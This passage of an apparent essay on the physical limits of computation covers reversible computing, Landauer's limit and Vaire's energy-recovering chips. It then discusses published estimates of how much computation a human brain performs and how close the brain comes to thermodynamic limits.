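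Thermodynamics allows such low error rates, and Bennett finds no fundamental obstacle to making both errors and heat as small as one likes. Raising the energy barrier between 0 and 1 from 23 kT to about 45 kT reduces thermal errors from one in 10^10 to one in 3 × 10^19. But parts can also cross the barrier by quantum tunnelling. Bennett's remedy is to make the parts larger and heavier, but then fewer of them fit in a kilogram. Radiation also causes errors.

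Running slowly to save heat can also make a Brownian computer less accurate. Bennett gives the example of a copying enzyme that makes one mistake in every 10,000 jumps. Driven at 0.1 kT per step, it needs about eleven forward jumps for each net step, so its error rate rises to about one in 1,000. At 10^-4 kT per step, the copy would be almost worthless. Cells use extra energy to copy DNA more accurately. A proofreading enzyme removes most of the wrong units, and the copying enzyme then tries again.

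### Wolpert's objection and Frank's case

David Wolpert, a specialist in stochastic thermodynamics, does not think that reversible logic avoids Landauer's limit in a reusable computer. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he argued that the machine must store enough information to undo its work, and that erasing this information and the old input before the next job "wipes out any energy savings". He added that physicists in his field regard logically reversible computing as a non-starter.

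Bennett's procedure answers the first part of this objection, because the backward run clears the stored history without erasing it. The input and the answer must still be erased eventually. Wolpert's conclusion is therefore correct for the three-bit circuit, where erasing three random inputs afterwards releases as much heat as running the two ordinary AND gates and erasing their answer. But it does not extend to long calculations. A program that takes 10^15 steps, with a million bits of input and a million of output, has to erase only two million bits. An ordinary computer that erased one bit per step would erase 500 million times as many. Since 100 watts is enough to erase 3.5 × 10^22 bits per second, erasing inputs and outputs alone would hardly limit a very powerful machine.

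Wolpert also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Condon and colleagues, which takes a milder position. It calls the research on reversible computing "important and groundbreaking" and uses some of its techniques. The paper still maintains that a computer must use energy to erase old inputs when it overwrites them, but accepts that intermediate values can be cleared by running backwards, though this takes extra memory. It also describes why the input is hard to get rid of when a program computes a one-way function, where the answer is easy to compute but the input is very hard to recover from the answer. No efficient reversible program can start with the input of such a function and finish with only the answer.

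The best-known advocate of reversible computing is Michael Frank, who worked on test systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s and later at Sandia National Laboratories. Since 2024 he has worked for Vaire Computing, a London company that develops reversible chips, so he has a professional stake in the question. In two papers summarised by Condon and colleagues, Frank accepts that releasing heat is not necessarily a loss, since the entropy of a random bit can in principle be taken back. He argues that the real loss occurs when a computer turns information it could still have used into heat, because that information soon becomes unrecoverable.

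Condon and colleagues attribute a similar loss to the separation between parts of a circuit. A gate that overwrites a bit has no access to data elsewhere on the chip that could have been used to reset it. Reversible logic avoids the loss by bringing the related data together. Frank also showed that a gate needs to be reversible only for the inputs it receives, so suitable gates may be easier to build than networks of Toffoli gates.

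The remaining disagreement is largely about design. Frank wants to avoid discarding information, while Condon and colleagues also consider gates that discard it but are tuned to the expected data. In their model, a circuit's layout can greatly affect how much energy it wastes. To check whether n random bits are all 1, a branching tree of gates wastes energy proportional to n. A chain that adds one bit at a time wastes only a small fixed amount, but it takes about n steps, compared with log n for the tree. These results assume ideal gates that work infinitely slowly, so they do not remove the extra energy needed to run faster.

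### Designs and working hardware

Kurzweil cites Eric Drexler's design for a mechanical computer made of sliding molecular rods, in which a knob on one rod blocks or frees the next. By Kurzweil's account it would perform 10^21 cps, equal to 100,000 human brains at his estimate of 10^16 cps each. Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* gives an efficiency of about 10^16 instructions per second per watt, so a machine of that speed would draw about 100 kilowatts. Nobody has built one. Bennett had earlier described a clockwork computer of loosely fitting parts that hold one another in place without friction. He acknowledged that it was unrealistic to assume perfectly hard parts.

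Superconducting circuits have come closest to the energies the theory describes. Tolpygo and colleagues moved bits in their ring using less energy than Landauer's limit. The ring performed no logic, but they regard moving bits with so little energy as a prerequisite for reversible logic, because every complex operation also has to move data.

Vaire works with ordinary silicon. Its first test chip, Ice River, is powered by a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth like a pendulum. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* stresses that this power supply is on the chip. That matters because a power supply can waste more energy than its adiabatic circuit saves.

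Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the company's figures for its chip, which uses a 22-nanometre process and a data frequency of 500 megahertz. Vaire reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds numbers. These factors make sense if they mean that a conventional circuit uses 1.77 or 1.41 times as much energy as Vaire's, a saving of 44 or 29 per cent. The article instead describes them as multiples of the energy a conventional circuit would dissipate, which can't be right because no circuit can recover more energy than it would otherwise have lost. The 29 per cent saving is consistent with the figure of around 30 per cent in TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*.

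The adder's result is more relevant, since an array of capacitors stores charge but computes nothing. Neither result covers a complete processor with memory, control circuits and long connections. Both also apply to only one operating speed, and the energy an adiabatic circuit uses depends strongly on how fast it runs. News reports also give a higher figure of 50 per cent. Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*, attributes it to initial tests, but Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, reports it as a prediction from simulations, made while Vaire was still waiting for the chip.

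Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder and chief technology officer, told FirstPrinciples that running the clock at half speed cuts power use to a quarter. Two such chips would do the work of one chip at full speed for half the power. This could suit a data centre that has room for more chips, but it is less useful for a machine limited to one kilogram.

In September, Vaire announced that MIT Technology Review had included Earley in its 2026 list of Innovators Under 35. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible within 15 years. According to Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, it currently has a small team, seed funding and proof-of-concept chips. Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology* (2025) reports that Vaire expects a future mechanical resonator to recover 99.97 per cent of the energy, and that Earley sees a possible 4,000-fold improvement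 in performance over 10 to 15 years. That recovery rate would reduce losses about 3,300-fold. If switching a bit now takes a million times Landauer's limit, as Thornton estimates, even a 4,000-fold reduction in energy would leave it at about 250 times the limit.

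## How much computation a human brain performs

Premise 2 concerns Y, the amount of computation a human brain performs. Y has no single value, because the brain doesn't do arithmetic on stored numbers and researchers differ on which brain events to count.

A nerve cell, or neuron, fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre. When the spike reaches a synapse with another neuron, it releases neurotransmitter molecules, which make that neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. This signal counts as one synaptic event, or as about 10,000 molecular events by Lloyd and Reilly's figure for the number of molecules released. A computer might need between one and a hundred FLOPs to reproduce the signal's effect.

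Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a brain can perform. A cleverer design might need far fewer. Carlsmith compares asking for the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s with asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. That question has no definite answer until someone specifies what the bricks have to do, but an engineer can estimate how many would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job.

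### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's own mechanisms. A process inside a cell can matter to a task only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The main calculation multiplies three numbers:

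synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike

The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in all. Carlsmith uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, well below the 10 to 100 in many earlier estimates, mainly because of the energy that firing requires. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire about 0.16 times per second on average. An average of 1.8 times per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

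The low estimate for the computation per spike is one FLOP. In a simple model, a spike changes the receiving cell's voltage by a fixed amount, the weight of the synapse, so a single addition can represent it. The high estimate of 100 FLOPs allows for complications. For example, the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one published estimate for modeling this is 40 FLOPs.

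Multiplying the lowest values for synapses, spikes per second and FLOPs per spike gives 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the highest gives 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s. Values near the middle, such as 3 × 10^14, 0.3 and 10, give about 10^15 FLOP/s.

A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. Simple models take 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electric currents through a cell's membrane, takes about a million, which is still only 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within the same range, though he is less sure. He expects other kinds of signal, such as chemicals that diffuse widely through the brain, to add little because they are slower, less precise or less common.

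The calculation assumes that a synapse needs no computation until a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and each update may take several FLOPs.

### How complicated a single neuron is

Some evidence suggests that these models of a neuron are much too simple. In a 2021 study, included in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron to the nearest millisecond. This took a network of five to eight layers. Most of the complexity came from the combined effect of NMDA receptors and the shape of the neuron's branches. When the researchers removed the effect of these receptors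 from the neuron model, a much smaller network was enough.

Carlsmith calculates that a seven-layer version needs about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 2 × 10^10 per neuron. He treats this as weak evidence, partly because a smaller network might do the same job. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) later presented a smaller model that matches the same kind of detailed simulation with a few thousand adjustable numbers instead of millions. If 5,000 such numbers each require a multiplication and an addition every millisecond, a neuron takes 10^7 FLOP/s and the brain 10^18, two thousand times less than Carlsmith's figure.

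Both networks imitate a computer model of a neuron, and nobody can yet record all of a living neuron's inputs to check that model. The size of a network also doesn't show how much useful computation the neuron does. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can, even though it may take a supercomputer to predict one.

### Scaling up from vision

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's (2020) summary of his study, also describes a functional method. This method estimates the computation needed for a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, at least roughly, then scales that estimate up to the whole brain.

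Estimates of the brain's computation often start from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is a thousand to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But the retina does more, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output more fully need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

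Carlsmith's other starting point is the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes. The image-recognition program EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10^9 FLOPs per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognise. Carlsmith supposes that fully human performance would take a hundred times as much, and that this task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. This gives an estimate of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these assumptions "very made-up", and different ones give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

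Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is required. He also considers an upper limit based on the brain's energy supply. The methods roughly agree, but this only modestly supports the estimates, because each method involves guesses that span several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith acknowledges how little is known about the way brains process information, and cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, an old and simple microprocessor. They could observe and control every part of it, yet the methods did not reveal how the chip processed information.

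### Estimates since 2020

Later work has mostly refined the inputs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give 86 billion neurons in the brain, 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex (the largest part of the cortex) and typical firing rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second. Multiplying the synapse count by the firing rates gives 8 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic events per second, within the upper part of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second for each watt, assuming 0.7 spikes per second. A brain using 20 watts would therefore perform 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second.

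*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, 9 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It assumes that every neuron fires as fast as its recovery time allows, 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. Lennie calculated that the brain would need more energy than the whole body uses if its neurons averaged just 13 spikes per second, so no living brain could run at the assumed rate.

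Researchers have not settled on a figure for how much computation a human brain performs. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, give or take a factor of ten. More data about synapses may not resolve the difference. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still an open question which biological details a faithful model needs.

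### Counting molecules

Lloyd and Reilly estimate how much molecular activity occurs in the brain, not how much computing power a machine would need to replace it. They define a "bio-op" as an elementary molecular change with a biological function, such as the making or breaking of a chemical bond. They estimate that the brain performs 10^19 neurotransmitter events per second (10^11 neurons × 10 spikes per second × 1,000 synapses × 10,000 molecules). At Carlsmith's firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same calculation gives 10^17 to 10^18 events per second.

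Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the whole human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second, about the same as their estimate for all the digital processors in the world. They get this figure by counting any functional change of state as an operation, much as Lloyd does in his work on physical limits. The number of operations then depends on the available power and the energy per operation. A chemical bond takes roughly 0.1 to 1 electronvolt. Lloyd and Reilly assume that computers perform about 10^10 operations per joule, or one per 600 million electronvolts. On these figures, a watt supports 600 million to 6 billion times as many operations in a cell as in a computer.

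The paper's published range for the body's total bio-ops per second is about sixteen times too high at both ends, given its own inputs. It assumes that 1 to 10 of the body's 100 watts go into bio-ops. One watt at 1 electronvolt per operation gives 6 × 10^18 operations per second, and ten watts at 0.1 electronvolts give 6 × 10^20.

Lloyd and Reilly's estimate for the world's processors is probably too low. It assumes ten to a hundred billion processors, each performing ten to a hundred billion operations per second. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the AI chips sold so far are equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. At roughly 10^15 FLOP/s each, these alone could perform 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, more than the top of the estimated range, 10^22 operations per second.

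The comparison also mixes units. Lloyd and Reilly define a computer's logical operation as the switching of a transistor, but their figure for each processor is closer to the number of instructions it executes. If a chip has ten billion transistors and 1 per cent of them switch in each cycle, it makes 10^17 switches per second at a billion cycles per second. Six thousand such chips would equal the highest corrected figure for the body. When elementary changes are counted the same way in both, one person does not out-compute all the world's data centres, although living cells may still use less energy for each change.

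Lloyd and Reilly also say that data centres in the United States draw about half a terawatt, ten times the energy its inhabitants get from food. The study they cite does not support this. Berkeley Lab (2025) summarises the study's finding as 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, which averages 20 gigawatts, one twenty-fifth of what Lloyd and Reilly say. In an update of the study, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate 192 terawatt-hours for 2024, or about 22 gigawatts. They put this at 4.7 per cent of US electricity use, so half a terawatt is close to what the entire country uses. At 100 watts per person, the country's some 340 million people take in about 34 gigawatts as food, more than the data centres used.

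### Kurian's protein fibres

In *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (2025), Philip Kurian, a physicist at Howard University, gets a much larger total from the same theory by counting flashes of ultraviolet light in the protein fibres that give cells their structure. These fibres contain many tryptophan molecules, which can share a single photon and release it together much faster than one molecule could alone. Kurian's group has observed this effect, called superradiance, in protein fibres at room temperature. He estimates that the bundle of fibres in one neuron could perform up to 10^13 operations per second, within a factor of a hundred of the Margolus–Levitin bound for the energy involved. For 10^11 neurons, this gives up to 10^24 operations per second.

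A brain could not sustain the maximum rate. Kurian calculates that removing errors at that rate would release up to about 10^5 watts, while the brain runs on 20 watts. The experiments also show only that the fibres emit light in this way, not that neurons compute with it.

The same difference in method explains their totals for the whole history of life on Earth. Kurian multiplies the number of fibres by their top speed and gets about 10^60 operations. Lloyd and Reilly divide the energy that living things actually capture by the energy of a chemical bond, and get 10^50 to 10^52. Kurian's total implies about 10^41 operations per second across all life. If each one emitted an ultraviolet photon, living things would radiate some 400,000 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. His figure is therefore best read as an upper bound. (Lloyd and Reilly misdescribe his work on this point.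 They attribute his lower total of 10^40 to superradiance, but it comes from ordinary neurons, and the 10^60 comes from the fibres.)

### The estimates beside the physical ceiling

The table compares these estimates with the ceiling of about 10^39 operations per second for a kilogram of cool matter. The last column again uses an illustrative figure of ten thousand elementary changes per FLOP or calculation. The other units already count physical events, so their ratios stay the same.

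| Estimate for the brain | Amount per second | Unit | Ceiling divided by estimate | After converting units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in spike trains (Lloyd and Reilly) | a few × 10^12 | operations | about 3 × 10^26 | same |
| Spikes at synapses (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^15 | synaptic events | 10^24 to 10^26 | same |
| Mechanistic method (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^17 | FLOPs | 10^22 to 10^26 | 10^18 to 10^22 |
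| More likely than not enough (Carlsmith) | 10^15 | FLOPs | 10^24 | 10^20 |
| Scaled up from retina networks (Carlsmith) | 10^16 to 10^20 | FLOPs | 10^19 to 10^23 | 10^15 to 10^19 |
| Matching the brain's regions (Kurzweil) | 10^16 | calculations | 10^23 | 10^19 |
| Simulating its neurons (Kurzweil) | 10^19 | calculations | 10^20 | 10^16 |
| Neurotransmitter events (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10^19 | molecular events | 10^20 | same |
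| A deep network for every neuron (Carlsmith) | 2 × 10^21 | FLOPs | 5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Protein fibres at top speed (Kurian) | 10^24 | light-driven operations | 10^15 | same |

The estimates differ by almost twelve orders of magnitude, and converting the units changes some ratios by another four orders. Even so, the smallest ratio is 5 × 10^13, far more than the modest version of the argument needs. Once the units match, Carlsmith's central estimate barely allows the ratio of 10^20 that the strong version needs, and only if the machine runs at the full physical limit.

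One published figure does exceed the ceiling. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that simulating the random behaviour of every molecule in a brain would take 10^43 FLOP/s. Calculating each molecule's motion with digital arithmetic takes far more steps than the motion itself. If the estimate is right, a cool one-kilogram computer could not simulate a brain in that much detail in real time, but a machine would not need to track the brain's molecules just to match what the brain can do.

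## Whether the brain is already close to the physical limit

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If evolution has already brought it close to the most that 20 watts can achieve, premises 2 and 3 leave a machine little room to do better at equal power. Estimates of the possible improvement range from a factor of about ten to a factor of a hundred million, largely because researchers compare the brain with different ideal machines.

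### The energy cap on the brain's computation

Carlsmith sets an upper limit by dividing the brain's power by the least heat that erasing a bit can release. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, Landauer's limit is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, so:

20 W / (3.0 × 10^-21 J) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

This cap depends on the temperature of the blood and skull, so cold air around the head does not raise it. The physicist Jess Riedel explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that the brain has to push its entropy out through the blood and skull.

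Suppose a machine erases ten bits for every FLOP. To match Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, it would erase 10^16 bits per second, and the cap is about 700,000 times higher. Ten erasures per FLOP is a low figure, about right for adding two ten-bit numbers and discarding the originals. The table also shows this ratio for ten thousand erasures per FLOP.

| Estimate for the brain | Room at ten erasures per FLOP | Room at ten thousand erasures per FLOP |
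|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 70 million | 70,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 700,000 | 700 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 7,000 | 7 |

Even a factor of 70 million is far below the factor of 10^20 in the strong version of the argument. At equal power, the strong version therefore requires reversible computing, however inefficient the brain is.

The cap also limits how much computation the brain can plausibly be doing. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* that computing systems generally erase about one bit per operation. Riedel thinks it very unlikely that reproducing the brain's work takes more than one FLOP for each bit it erases. If they are right, matching the brain would take no more than about 10^22 FLOP/s. The estimate that gives every neuron its own deep network, 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, is only just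 under the cap. Kurian's 10^24 operations per second would be about 150 times the cap if each operation erased a bit.

Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that the calculation is legitimate as a first rough bound, but a rigorous version would take a large research project. Landauer's formula describes a fall in entropy during a computation, but the brain constantly takes in new data and its total entropy hardly changes. The brain's bits are also correlated over long distances, and it has more than one heat bath.

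The brain could escape the cap if it computed reversibly, but Kaplan sees no sign that it does. Neurons make their signals large enough to stand out from noise, and chemicals diffuse between them. Both processes create entropy that the cell never recovers. Riedel adds that the brain's tasks involve discarding information. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce the information they carry to a decision to dodge left or right.

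### The case that the brain is far from the cap

All three physicists expect the brain to perform far fewer erasures than the cap allows. Riedel notes that most of what happens in a brain, such as maintaining its cells, produces entropy without computing anything. Some biological signals use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to convey about five bits. Kaplan thinks the true figure is far below the cap, and compares the calculation to using the world's population as an upper limit on fraudulent votes in an American election. He expects most of the brain's computation to be visible in the signals between neurons. Neurons differ little between species, and he finds it implausible that animals with very few of them do large hidden computations inside each cell.

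Wolpert also expects neurons to be very inefficient, because a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its spikes. But he cautions that the brain consumes so much energy that evolution has probably optimised it heavily, and that some biological processes come close to the limit. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions, use only about a hundred times as much energy as Landauer's bound requires.

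The best-known figure for the brain's inefficiency comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He claims that the brain uses roughly half a million times as much energy for its computation as thermodynamics requires at body temperature, because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can fire again. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. The enzyme may be close to 100 per cent efficient, but evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to refine it.

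Yudkowsky does not derive his figure, though it is close to the 700,000 that follows from the cap at ten erasures per FLOP. He uses it to support a different conclusion, that a mind as capable as a human's could run on fewer floating-point operations than the brain uses. That conclusion also depends on his claims about algorithms, because a device can waste energy on every operation without performing any unnecessary operations.

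### Cannell's case that the brain is close

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He argues that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with the same power, size and training data. He thinks this greatly affects how fast artificial intelligence will progress. If the brain were a million times less efficient than practical limits allow, hardware could still improve about a millionfold after machines had matched it, whereas if the brain is already near those limits, matching it will use up most of the possible improvement.

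Cannell's calculation starts with the roughly one electronvolt that a bit needs to withstand thermal noise. An ordinary irreversible device turns all of that energy into heat, so he counts the full amount as the energy used per bit. This alone cuts the room for improvement by a factor of 54, from 700,000 to about 12,000.

Cannell treats a synapse as an analog multiplier, a device that represents numbers by physical quantities rather than digits. It multiplies the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. If the result depends on N charged particles crossing a membrane at random, their number fluctuates by about the square root of N. Distinguishing 256 levels, or eight bits, therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell puts the number at about 100,000 and finds that it matches estimates of how many ions cross the membrane when a typical synapse receives a signal. At the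 brain's low voltage, one multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, so the synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt for 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second.

The wires between neurons need a similar amount of power. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, each of which uses up to one electronvolt to pass a bit to the next. This model predicts about 10^-13 joules per bit per millimetre, close to what wires on real chips use. His figures for the brain imply about a million kilometres of fibres carrying ten bits per second on average, and he estimates that they need 0.1 to 1 watt in total.

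Synapses and wires together would need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times that minimum. If the brain runs on 20 watts, it uses 10 to 100 times the minimum. He concludes that it is probably "within an OOM or so" (an order of magnitude) of the limit for its size. A smaller brain would have shorter wires, and he allows that the brain could be a few orders of magnitude short of the best machine of any size.

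The argument addresses a gap in the simple cap. Landauer's limit gives the minimum energy for an erasure, but not how many erasures a useful operation takes or how far its result has to travel. But the result is sensitive to the assumed precision, because each additional bit quadruples the number of particles. Cannell cites measurements of about five bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and at five bits the minimum would be 64 times lower than at eight. He replies that the average depends mainly on the most precise synapses.

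### The 2023 reply and Cannell's clarification

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, responds that each of these steps adds an assumption that thermodynamics does not require. A machine can recover most of the energy that keeps a bit stable and release only kT ln 2 when it erases the bit. It can also multiply digitally. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers requires erasing at most 16 input bits, which takes about 0.3 electronvolts instead of 6,000. If the randomness of analog signals is useful to the brain, a machine could take random bits from its surroundings, which absorbs heat instead of releasing it.

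The figure of 0.3 electronvolts assumes that the multiplier erases no information during the calculation, which would require reversible logic. An ordinary eight-bit multiplier has roughly 300 logic gates. The next table shows how the minimum energy rises under more conventional assumptions, with ten short lengths of wire for each gate.

| One eight-bit multiplication at body temperature | Energy | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
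|---|---|---|
| Reversible logic, erasing only the 16 input bits | 0.3 eV | 16 |
| 300 gates, each erasing one bit at Landauer's limit | 6 eV | 300 |
| 300 gates, each losing 1 eV | 300 eV | 16,000 |
| The same gates with ten lengths of wire each, at 1 eV per length | 3,300 eV | 180,000 |
| Cannell's analog synapse | 6,000 eV | 320,000 |
| The brain's 20 watts, shared among 10^14 synaptic events per second | 1.2 million eV | 70 million |

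Yudkowsky and Cannell can therefore both be roughly right about the same brain. It is tens of millions of times above the limit for a single erasure, yet perhaps a few hundred times above the least that a conventional machine would need for the same multiplication. (Cannell's own figure for a digital synapse is higher, about 100,000 electronvolts, because he includes storing and updating the strength of the connection.)

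In the comments on the reply, Cannell said that he had always meant conventional irreversible computers, which include the ones people now build and, in his view, the brain. He agreed that he should be more careful to say "limits for conventional computation". He also accepted that a reversible computer could eventually be more energy-efficient than the brain, though he doubted that one would be practical on Earth. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he had argued that Yudkowsky must have meant conventional machines too, since the energy used to pump ions would be irrelevant to a comparison with reversible ones. DaemonicSigil objects that an appeal to thermodynamics sounds almost as certain as a mathematical proof, whereas the claim that superconducting wires are impractical is only a judgement about what future inventors can do.

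The remaining disagreement about physics was over Cannell's claim that reliably erasing a particular bit must use about one electronvolt, and that kT ln 2 applies only to an erasure that is infinitely slow or fails half the time. DaemonicSigil tested this with a simulation in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). A particle starts on either side of a high energy barrier. The procedure moves it gently into the middle, where the barrier no longer separates the two possibilities, and then pushes it to one side. This took 0.81 kT on average, with one failure in 10^15, while the usual method of lifting the particle over the barrier took about 20 kT. The lower-energy erasure was slower, lasting about 1,200 times the typical interval between jumps.

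Cannell objected that changing the height of the barrier would itself require reliable bits. DaemonicSigil replied that the barrier moves the same way every time, so its motion carries no information to erase. The feedback-trap experiment supports this reply, because the average work approached 0.71 kT even though the barrier was 13 kT high. Michael Frank, whose papers Cannell had cited for the figure of one electronvolt, wrote in the comments that he had been describing conventional circuits that discard the energy of each signal. He agreed that better procedures exist in theory, but warned that they take longer and that most analyses leave out the energy needed to control them.

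### The dispute over wires

Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Even the energy that set it moving can be recovered when it stops. The argument that the brain is nearly optimal therefore depends heavily on whether ordinary wires have a minimum energy of their own.

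This became the main topic of a public contest. In April 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, which drew more than a hundred comments. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, was one of the four winners. His *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) rejects the model of a wire as a row of tiles. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises gradually, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it, so no part has to erase an old bit and copy a new one.

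Byrnes attributes the losses on today's chips to a mismatch in voltage. A signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the noise in a wire, but an ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so chips use about 500 millivolts for both wires and transistors. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the loss is about 500,000 times larger than it would be at 0.7 millivolts. Tiny voltage converters or new kinds of switch could remove most of this loss. Researchers have demonstrated some of them in the laboratory, but Byrnes does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

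Another winner, who posts as spxtr, gave an existing product as a counterexample. A thick coaxial cable loses about 0.05 × 10^-15 joules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than the lowest value Cannell's model allowed. Cannell then withdrew the word "fundamental" and said he had meant a trade-off, since a cable that saves this energy takes up far more space. Thin nerve fibres and the copper wires on chips use similar amounts of energy per bit per nanometre, and he still takes this as a sign of a real barrier because evolution and engineers worked with very different materials. Byrnes thinks it is a coincidence that Cannell's proposed limit for wires roughly matches the losses on actual chips.

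How close an axon appears to Landauer's limit depends on the length to which the limit is applied. Cannell cites an estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that a spike uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules for each millimetre of an insulated axon. That is only about twice Landauer's limit for each nanometre, so the axon looks almost perfectly efficient if one accepts the tile model, which applies the limit to every nanometre. But a spike that carries a single bit one millimetre uses 1.7 million times the limit for erasing that bit.

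In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged the contest as a layman, reported moving from strong sympathy with Cannell's view to much more scepticism. The judge wrote that the tile model "seems likely invalid", but that many of the points about design trade-offs still seemed sensible. The critics have the better case on the physics, because neither reliable erasure nor wire length imposes the minimum energy use that Cannell assumed. Cannell also doubts that anyone can recover the energy of bits efficiently or send millivolt signals across a crowded chip. Those doubts are reasonable, but they concern engineering rather than physical limits. How precise a synapse needs to be is a question for neuroscience.

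### What measurements of neurons show

*The metabolic cost of neural information* (Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson, 1998) estimated the energy that cells in a blowfly's retina use to transmit visual signals. Sending one bit across a chemical synapse took about 10^4 molecules of ATP. Sending it as an electrical signal within a cell took 10^6 to 10^7. One ATP molecule supplies about half an electronvolt, or 28 times Landauer's limit at body temperature. Sending a bit across the synapse therefore used about 300,000 times the limit, and sending it as an electrical signal used 30 million to 300 million times the limit.

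The result for the synapse almost exactly matches Yudkowsky's figure, but at about 5,000 electronvolts per bit, it is also close to Cannell's 6,000 for an analog multiplication. Synapses may therefore be reasonably good analog devices and still use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. The brain's electrical signals are harder to reconcile with the claim that it is nearly optimal.

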